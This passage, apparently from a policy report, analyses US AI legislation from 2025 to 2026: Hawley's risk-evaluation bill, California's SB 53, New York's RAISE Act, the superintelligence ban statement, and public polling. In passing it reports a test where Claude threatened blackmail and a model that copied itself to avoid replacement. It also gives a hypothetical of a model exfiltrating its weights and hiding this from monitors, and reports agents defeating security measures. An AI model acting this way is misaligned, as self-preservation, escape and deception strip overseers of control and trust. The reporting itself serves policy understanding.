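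In *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, the libertarian magazine Reason argued that both of Hawley's bills would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products when they could be keeping America ahead. It also considered fears of imminent job losses overblown and called the nationalisation clause ominous. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, described S. 2938 as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

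Reason's argument about jobs answers Hawley's statements better than it answers the bill, which would require tests even if AI never replaced any workers. Its article also described the programme as one of "testing and approval", but the bill does not require approval. Ball's phrase is more accurate than that error might suggest, because an official who can keep asking for documents can delay a release indefinitely. Giving the department a deadline and clearly defining what counts as taking part would address much of his objection without weakening the tests.

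No redrafting of the bill would settle all of the disagreement. MIRI's analysis listed among the bill's benefits a "precedent for imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary". Reason feared that precedent. People who expect superintelligence to be dangerous want the government to be able to slow developers down, while people who don't expect this see only the drawbacks of delay.

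### One bill among 85

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025), updated that December, has 85 entries for bills and resolutions in Congress. The table below counts each entry once, by the main subject of its title and description. House and Senate versions of a bill count separately where the tracker lists them separately.

| Main subject | Entries | Bills |
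|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
| Children | 7 | Protecting Our Children in an AI World, AWARE, LIFE with AI, PROACTIV, CHAT, GUARD (on chatbots), SAFE BOTs |
| Deepfakes and intimate images | 4 | TAKE IT DOWN, Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation, No FAKES, Protect Elections from Deceptive AI |
| Fraud | 7 | QUIET, Preventing Deep Fake Scams (two entries), AI PLAN, DETECT, Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention, AI Fraud Deterrence |
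| China and other foreign adversaries | 7 | Decoupling from China, China Technology Transfer Control, FIGHT China, Protection Against Foreign Adversarial AI, No Adversarial AI, GAIN AI, a bill for annual reports on China's AI |
| Everything else | 59 | Health care, small business, energy, weather and other subjects |

The tracker even has six entries on weather technology, such as better tornado warnings. A broader counting rule would raise the total for loss of control to seven, the same as for children. It would add the TEST AI and VET AI Acts on evaluation, the two Advanced AI Security Readiness entries, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the Reliable AI Research Act, which would offer prizes for research on how AI models reach their outputs. But the tracker's descriptions of these six additions do not mention loss of control, and legislators could support all of them without believing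 that loss of control is a risk.

The list is also incomplete. It leaves out John Moolenaar's bill on tracking chips and Hawley and Blumenthal's July bill on using copyrighted works to train AI, so the totals indicate proportions rather than a full count.

Hawley's bills are similarly varied. The tracker lists him as a sponsor of five, on China, product liability, chatbots used by children, layoffs and risk evaluation. Neal Dunn, the Florida Republican who had asked about the blackmail test in June, joined Ted Lieu in November on a bill to increase penalties for people who use AI to commit financial crimes.

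Only one of the 85, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had become law. Ted Cruz sponsored it in the Senate, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The act addressed a harm that had already happened to identifiable people, and it placed few requirements on the companies that build AI models.

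S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat Cruz's moratorium, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said that Blackburn, who chairs a subcommittee, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but expected the industry to resist. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed her as the only one of the committee's 28 members to sign on and showed no action on the bill since the day the senators introduced it. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

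## The state laws of 2025 in California and New York

On 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He had vetoed SB 1047 exactly a year earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws address catastrophic risk and now name loss of control, but neither sets a standard that a model must meet before release.

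### What Newsom's experts told him

Newsom appointed a working group to supply the evidence he had found missing from SB 1047. It was led by Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against the bill; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group circulated a draft report in March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June.

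*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill. It listed loss of control, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence". It also warned that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive people and evade oversight, and gave this as a reason to monitor how companies use models internally as well as what they release. Many of these passages appear in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing that July.

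The group mainly argued that companies can hold evidence the public lacks. Tobacco companies knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their own models, so a state that waits for public proof may be waiting for something only the companies have. The group therefore favoured rules that would produce evidence. Developers would publish their risk assessments and report serious incidents, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and independent evaluators would check the companies' work.

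### From the report to the bill

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, three weeks before the final report. At that stage the bill mainly contained whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, so the vote is weak evidence of support for AI safety rules. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) explains that the Assembly later added the duties to publish and report.

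The experts wrote in their report of "unclear but growing evidence". Wiener's statement in support of the bill mentioned "growing evidence" but left out "unclear", which made the experts sound surer than they were. The July draft had the legislature declare that "there is growing evidence" that carelessly developed AI could pose catastrophic risks, including "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The final text keeps that list, which comes almost word for word from the report, but declares only that "there is concern" about such risks, a weaker claim than the experts made.

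The committee staff's analysis goes beyond the report, citing the 2023 extinction statement and describing the test in which Claude threatened blackmail. It also describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor. The staff acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the risk from rogue AI. The law's own findings cite the working group and legislative hearings but none of this material.

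### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

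- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill did not require companies to disclose internal use. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

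Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law does not use the word "superintelligence".

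Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The law sets no limit on how much risk a developer may take. A company could publish a framework with weak safeguards and comply by following it. It could also weaken a good framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it cannot legally promise one thing and do another, which constrains companies that had made their promises voluntarily.

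### What the negotiations removed

SB 53 was strongest in July 2025, when Wiener accepted amendments from the Assembly committee. By September he had dropped many of them. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the cuts and says they were made "to address opposition concerns".

A hypothetical case shows the difference. A developer with $600 million in revenue uses a model for research inside the company. The model copies its weights to a rented server and hides this from the monitoring software. Engineers find the copy a week later and delete it, and nobody is hurt.

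| Question | July 2025 draft | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company report the escape? | Yes, within 15 days | Only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Who sees its assessments of risk from internal use? | The public, with redactions | The Office of Emergency Services, in a confidential summary |
| Must it say whether it can promptly shut down its copies of the model? | Yes | No |
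| Does an outsider check that it follows its own safety plan? | Yes, every year from 2030 | No, though it must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Does the law protect a contractor who raises the alarm? | Yes | No, only employees who work on such risks |
| What is the highest fine for knowingly repeating a dangerous violation? | $10 million | $1 million |

The change to incident reporting matters most for loss of control. Under the July draft, companies would have had to report any unauthorised removal of a model's weights. The law requires a report only when the removal leads to death or injury, unless another category applies. A reporting system should collect escapes that hurt nobody, because they are early warnings, but in many cases the company will now decide whether to tell the state about them. The narrower rule spares officials many reports of minor security breaches, but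 requiring reports only when the model itself escapes would have done that too.

The revenue threshold also rose, from $100 million to $500 million. A developer with $300 million in revenue must still report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and languages. But the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not fine this smaller developer for failing to report or publish.

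Some changes went against the companies. The July draft capped the fine for a harmless, unknowing violation at $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to correct it. The law has no such grace period. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained that a company might be fined $1 million for a paperwork error.

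The Assembly passed the final version on 12 September by 45 to 7, according to the Senate's analysts. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 votes in favour, probably because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the US Senate was still considering the moratorium on state AI laws. The bill's main sponsor in the Assembly was Alex Bores, a Democrat and former software engineer. It required large developers to write and publish a safety plan and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a prohibition that SB 53 never included. Fines could reach $10 million for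 a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York governors can, unusually, agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes changes afterwards, known as chapter amendments. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, drew attention to this power in October, when the bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision.

Opponents used the six months to press for changes or a veto. In November, the political committee Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Its funders included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The choice may have deterred other legislators from proposing similar bills, but it is weak evidence of what influenced Hochul, who was not the target. By then she also had an easier option than a veto, because California had enacted a text that at least one leading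 developer supported.

Hochul signed the act in December after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along California's lines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has the fullest comparison of the two states' laws. An earlier version of the New York act covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, as well as cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones ("distilled" models). The final version uses California's computing and revenue thresholds instead and drops the rule on distilled models. It also lowers the number of casualties that makes an event catastrophic from 100 to 50, the number in California's law.

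The law also dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in an early version. CSIS reports that the audits met "fierce opposition".

New York remained stricter than California in a few respects. It still gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days. It also requires them to keep the state informed about who owns them and lets regulators write further rules, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a 2026 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

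The amendments that weakened the RAISE Act also added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks. The earlier text covered weapons and serious crimes committed with little human involvement, but CSIS found that loss of control became a separate category only in the final changes. Companies had little reason to oppose including it once the law mainly required them to describe how they handle the risk. The number of laws that mention loss of control is therefore a poor measure of how seriously legislators took it.

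### Expert advice or a bill companies could accept

Supporters of SB 53 argued, sometimes together, that it was based on the experts' report and that it required little of companies. In a joint letter, Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, and its allies wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53" and called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Both statements were meant to win votes, and the first was also meant to remind Newsom that the experts were his own.

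There is strong evidence that the report influenced the law's contents. Wiener added the publication and reporting rules after the report came out. The July committee analysis links several amendments to specific passages in the report, and the law's description of the danger borrows the report's wording. Newsom also wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that SB 53 "built on the recommendations" in the report.

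However, legislators ignored the report where it was inconvenient. Chayes and colleagues had called for independent evaluation, which the final bill did not require. They had also cautioned against using company size to decide which developers to cover, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek had shown. SB 53 uses company size anyway. The trade groups quoted this warning when they opposed the bill, and on this point they had read the report correctly. Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047, yet he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test.

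The other explanation is that the laws passed because their sponsors had reduced them to things companies already did. Anthropic, the only leading developer among SB 53's listed supporters, told legislators that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Anthropic had also recently suggested the $100 million revenue threshold that appeared in the July draft. The legislature declared in the law that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks.

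Anthropic also argued for turning a voluntary practice into law, saying that competition might otherwise push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The argument is sensible, though it also suited a company that would have to change little to comply.

This explanation also has a weakness, because California's legislature had already passed the stronger bill. The Senate's final vote on SB 1047 was 30 to 9, almost the same as the 29 to 8 vote for SB 53. Weakening the bill may have gained votes in the Assembly, but Wiener already had a majority there in 2024. Newsom was the one who changed his decision, and he got a report from his own experts and a milder bill at the same time, so nobody can tell from California alone which of them he needed.

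New York helps to separate the effect of the expert report from the effect of the concessions. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act days before the California group published its final report, so a state legislature could pass a bill on catastrophic risk without an official expert report. Hochul had no equivalent panel, and she signed only after the sponsors accepted weaker rules. The comparison is imperfect, since she had California's law to copy, which the report had influenced. But both governors signed after large concessions and only one had commissioned a report, so the concessions seem to explain the signatures better.

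They do not explain why the laws are about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies that wanted only a light rule could have supported one on almost any subject. The legislators and groups behind these bills chose catastrophic risk because they took the warnings seriously, and the companies had written their voluntary frameworks partly in response to such warnings. CSIS compared state bills and concluded that the strictest versions had failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. In both states, the warnings influenced the subject of the law more than its strength.

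### The two laws in late 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, that includes the independent audits California and New York had dropped. Attempts in Congress to override state rules still threaten the California and New York laws.

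It is too early to say whether SB 53 makes anyone safer. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services need not publish its annual, anonymised summaries until 2027. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That criticism is hard to answer because SB 53 does not require audits, so the state has no routine way of learning that a company has broken its own rules.

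In September 2026, Newsom signed a separate law that creates a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks, and sets standards of independence and transparency for AI auditors. His executive order of 18 September told the state's Government Operations Agency to implement recently enacted AI oversight laws faster, as MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported. The order's push for independent oversight is based on this new law, not on SB 53. Certifying auditors makes it easier to require audits later, but does not itself require every large developer to hire an auditor.

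The order also revived the idea of a "kill switch", which had been in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). CSIS, whose analysis ran to June 2026, had found that the idea had lost support and that none of the newer bills it examined in four states included one. As reasons for the order, Newsom cited recent apparent attempts by people to make biological weapons with AI products, and recent cases of AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security measures. Five days later, he named experts to help carry out the order, including the work on a kill switch (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

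## Public opinion and the Statement on Superintelligence, autumn 2025

In the autumn of 2025, people who feared superintelligence took their case to the general public. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everybody, and that governments should agree to stop anyone from building one. On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing it.

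### The book in Washington

The book became a New York Times bestseller, and The New Yorker and The Guardian named it one of the best books of the year, according to *MIRI Newsletter 125*. Politicians were more cautious. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* reported that many members of Congress, officials and aides had declined to comment publicly before publication, often after praising the book in private. These refusals are stronger evidence than the private praise, because MIRI had no reason to exaggerate them, while it is easy to be polite to an author's colleagues.

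Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy of the book at a House hearing in January 2026. He recommended it and complained that the AI companies were not really focused on the danger in its title. Sherman had been worried about superintelligent machines since at least 2007, so the book helped him make his point but probably did not change his opinion.

Yudkowsky and Soares also briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders wrote of "a very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He mentioned this fear after discussing AI's effects on the economy, politics, warfare, emotional wellbeing, the environment and children. In September 2026 he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called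 him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

The authors may have influenced Sanders, but some politicians were using similar language before the book came out. The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, quotes one who worried in the summer of 2025 that the AI race might be "the race to be the first to lose control".

### What the statement asked for

The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan had "strong public buy-in". The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause on every model more powerful than GPT-4. The new prohibition had no time limit, but it did not apply to existing products.

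The statement was also much more demanding than the 2023 sentence on extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed that sentence but were not among the signatories the institute announced in October.

The signatories it announced spanned an unusually wide range of political views. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, as did Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Mark Beall, who had testified to the House select committee in June, also supported the statement. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development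 of Superintelligence* mentions seven former members of Congress but no current ones.

The Future of Life Institute had more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of the launch, and Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reported 29,000 later that week. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the count above 50,000, and the institute's next newsletter put it at almost 65,000. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* later gave a count of 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The institute listed 134,015 signatures in March 2026 or later.

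Even the last figure is only about 0.04% of the US population, and people anywhere in the world could sign. A petition can show that Bannon and Rice agree on something, but it doesn't measure voters' opinions.

The statement's wording would also be hard to turn into a bill. Someone would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and "public buy-in" could mean a referendum, a vote in Congress or a favorable opinion poll. Signatories also described the statement differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, although the text uses the word "prohibition".

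### Polls on rules, pauses and bans

The institute released its own poll with the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette had surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that companies were trying to build "superhuman AI", that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. They also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks.

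Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. Only 30% chose "never". The 64% figure is therefore evidence of support for a conditional ban, as the statement proposed, rather than a permanent one.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further than the poll's findings when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently got this figure by subtracting from 100% the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development. But in the same poll, 16% of adults were classed as willing to see superhuman AI developed under current conditions, and another 16% as ambiguous.

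How a pollster asks about a pause makes an even bigger difference. When Bryson Gillette asked people whether they supported several policies, one at a time, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for the pace of development and asked which was closest to their own view. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down.

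Much of the gap probably comes from the number of options, although the two questions differ in other ways and the polls were a year apart. A person who would like AI companies to slow down may well say yes to a pause if that is the only option offered, then prefer the milder option when it is available. Someone could therefore cite the first poll to claim that most Americans want a pause, or the second to claim that most do not. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to the second poll's result.

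Support for a ban was high well before the campaign. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reported that 63% of US adults supported banning smarter-than-human AI in 2023. Its nationally representative surveys that year each had just over 1,000 respondents. The 63% figure is close to Bryson Gillette's 64%, but the questions differed too much to show whether opinion had changed.

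However, people are less hostile to AI in general. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits.

Support for regulation is less sensitive to wording, but several of the pollsters who measured it have a political position. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), campaigns for AI safety rules. The Searchlight Institute, whose results appear in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), is a Democratic-leaning think tank. Navigator Research, which published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a progressive polling project. Two universities, Quinnipiac and Rutgers (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 2026), provide a check on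 these pollsters' results.

| Pollster | When and whom | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, paid by the Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 adults | Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | 73% in favour |
| Searchlight Institute, in Lau and colleagues | Published Dec 2025 | Is the government doing too little or too much to regulate AI? | 67% too little, 12% too much |
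| AI Policy Institute, a campaign group | June 2026, voters | Choices between policies for advanced AI | Mandatory standards beat every alternative |
| Rutgers University | August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026, adults | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% in favour, 9% against |
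| Navigator Research | October 2026 | More or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

Navigator's figure had risen by six points since December 2025 and stood at 61% among Republicans. The campaigners' results are not obviously higher than the universities', which is reassuring, though campaign groups can still steer respondents. One question in the poll by the AI Policy Institute (2026) mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks while explaining the purpose of government tests of AI models. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Its *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reported that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI systems, which few people would say they opposed.

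The consensus weakens when pollsters ask who should regulate AI. In December 2025, voters in a Fox News poll were divided over whether Congress should take control of AI development or the industry should monitor itself. In May 2026, 51% of the 1,002 voters in another Fox News poll wanted to coordinate regulation with other countries, and 49% wanted the United States to act alone. This near-even split offers little support to those who think superintelligence requires a treaty.

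Estimates of how many people think AI is moving too fast also vary. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought so in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people on 24–28 September 2026, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) had reported the same month that only half of voters thought so.

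### How many people fear loss of control

In a Quinnipiac poll published in September 2026, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about this without expecting it to happen. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

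By that measure, 27% of voters are far more pessimistic than the median AI researcher, whose estimate in 2023 was 5%. Some of these voters may have been expressing a general dislike of AI, as people often do in polls, rather than giving a considered forecast.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more. 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A law on catastrophic risk that covered only misuse would therefore probably address most people's main worry. But a third is a large share for a danger that had barely come up in politics three years earlier.

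In the Bryson Gillette poll, 66% called the chance that superhuman AI would become impossible to control a good reason not to develop it, while 67% called solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop it. Worry was highest among people who knew the most about what current AI can do, 79% of whom saw possible extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew the least. This correlation doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them more worried.

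### Jobs, children and data centres

Most Americans who worry about AI have more ordinary concerns than superintelligence. In March 2026, 70% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that advances in AI were likely to reduce job opportunities. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% had a lot or some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In May 2026, 78% of adults told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to replace human workers. The top concerns in the Searchlight poll were job losses, privacy and misinformation. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), the first in its series, found in April 2025 that people disagreed about AI's effects on society but largely shared a worry about the youngest generation.

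These worries do not depend on anyone losing control of an AI system, and some do not even require AI to go wrong. A perfectly obedient AI that took everyone's job would satisfy the safety researchers' main demand and still be very unpopular. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a November 2026 poll in which Blue Rose Research asked roughly 2,000 Americans about the futures that Silicon Valley hopes to create. Respondents did not find those futures desirable.

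When pollsters ask separately about AI's effect on workers and about losing control of AI, people often say they worry about both. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and a similar share wanted the same for keeping AI under human control. A politician could probably present a safety law as a response to either worry, as Josh Hawley did when he described a bill about superintelligence mainly in terms of work and civil liberties.

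General attitudes toward AI have changed surprisingly little during 2026. In September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, even though OpenAI's agents had hacked another company between the two polls. But a question about daily life would probably miss much of the alarm that the hack caused.

### How much the issue weighs with voters

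Very few voters choose a candidate because of AI. In The Argument's poll, 6% put it among their top two issues. While 27% thought human extinction likely, 25% of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two, so about 2% both expected extinction and treated AI as a priority.

In other polls, even fewer people named AI as a top issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of Transformer published just before the midterm elections, cited a New York Times/Siena poll that asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words. Less than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. These results are not comparable with The Argument's, because people had one choice instead of two, and an open question picks up only what is already on their minds. Navigator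 found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still ranked it below inflation and the economy.

Campaigns nevertheless spent money on the subject. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. The party's House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key races, often to attack Republicans over tax breaks for data centre developers. Campaign appeals were mostly about electricity bills, jobs and corruption, but one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

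*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, in a survey apparently by Bryson Gillette. This opposition is not evidence that the issue changed anyone's vote. Two days after the election, Kleinman (2026), the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, presented the results as a success for the movement in *The pro-human movement is winning*. Hashim and colleagues had predicted more cautiously that no candidate could credibly attribute a win or loss to AI, although a small group of committed voters might matter in close races. They pointed out that gun safety and abortion had never been top-five issues for most voters either.

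### The second attempt at preemption

After the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025, supporters of preemption turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress also had to pass. House Republican leaders explored adding preemption to it in November, and President Trump publicly asked Congress for a single federal standard. But governors, attorneys general and members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December.

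Congress refused to override the states, but it was willing to work on other AI measures. Lau and colleagues explain that the defence law requires intelligence agencies to track how safe, fair and effective their AI models are, and stops them from forcing suppliers to make a model favour particular viewpoints. A House subcommittee also approved 18 bills on children's online safety that month, including one on chatbots that talk to minors.

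Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December. It required the Justice Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to develop a policy denying states with such laws some money from the broadband programme that Ted Cruz had used in his version of the moratorium. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants. The administration argued that the country needed one set of rules to keep pace with China.

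An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution already overrode it, or put enough money at risk that the state backed down. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order "can't block states" and promised to keep regulating. Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable" in a post he later deleted. The order could still discourage states, because its term "onerous" is vague and a legislator considering a bill like California's SB 53 could not be sure whether the bill would qualify.

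David Sacks, Trump's main adviser on AI, promised not to target state laws on children's safety, but he made no such promise about laws on catastrophic risk. Marsha Blackburn's compromise with Cruz in June had also left those laws unprotected.

### Whether opinion constrained Congress

The polls fit the idea that public opinion helped defeat preemption. Most people wanted more regulation, and overriding state laws without replacing them would have meant less. When the AI Policy Institute tested several proposals in June 2026, preempting state laws was the least popular. Sacks's promise also suggests that the White House knew which state laws would be most politically damaging to attack.

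However, large majorities have not been enough to move Congress, which has not required independent safety standards even though 86% of adults support them. Most voters seem to expect this inaction. In May 2026, 67% told CBS News that the government probably or certainly would not act on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who preferred one party were split almost evenly, so neither party was clearly losing votes by doing nothing.

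It is also much easier to block a proposal in Congress than to pass one, so preemption could have failed even without opposition from voters. Governors and attorneys general opposed both attempts for their own reasons. The second attempt never reached a recorded vote, so members' votes can't be compared with opinion in their states. Most plausibly, public opinion gave opponents of preemption political cover, and few members feared losing their seats over the issue.

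Better evidence would come from comparing members of the same party. If Republicans from states with more worried voters resisted preemption more than other Republicans, after allowing for their governors' positions and their donors, that would suggest public opinion influenced them. National polls of one to three thousand people are too small to measure voters' worry in each state. Leaders' private vote counts or campaign memos could also show that members cited their constituents before changing position. Field experiments can test the effect of telling legislators what their voters think.

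Public opinion's influence on Congress would be easier to judge if Congress considered a preemption bill that governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups accepted but most voters still opposed. If Congress rejected that bill too, public opinion would be a much more likely reason.

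## The organisations that brought the warnings to legislators

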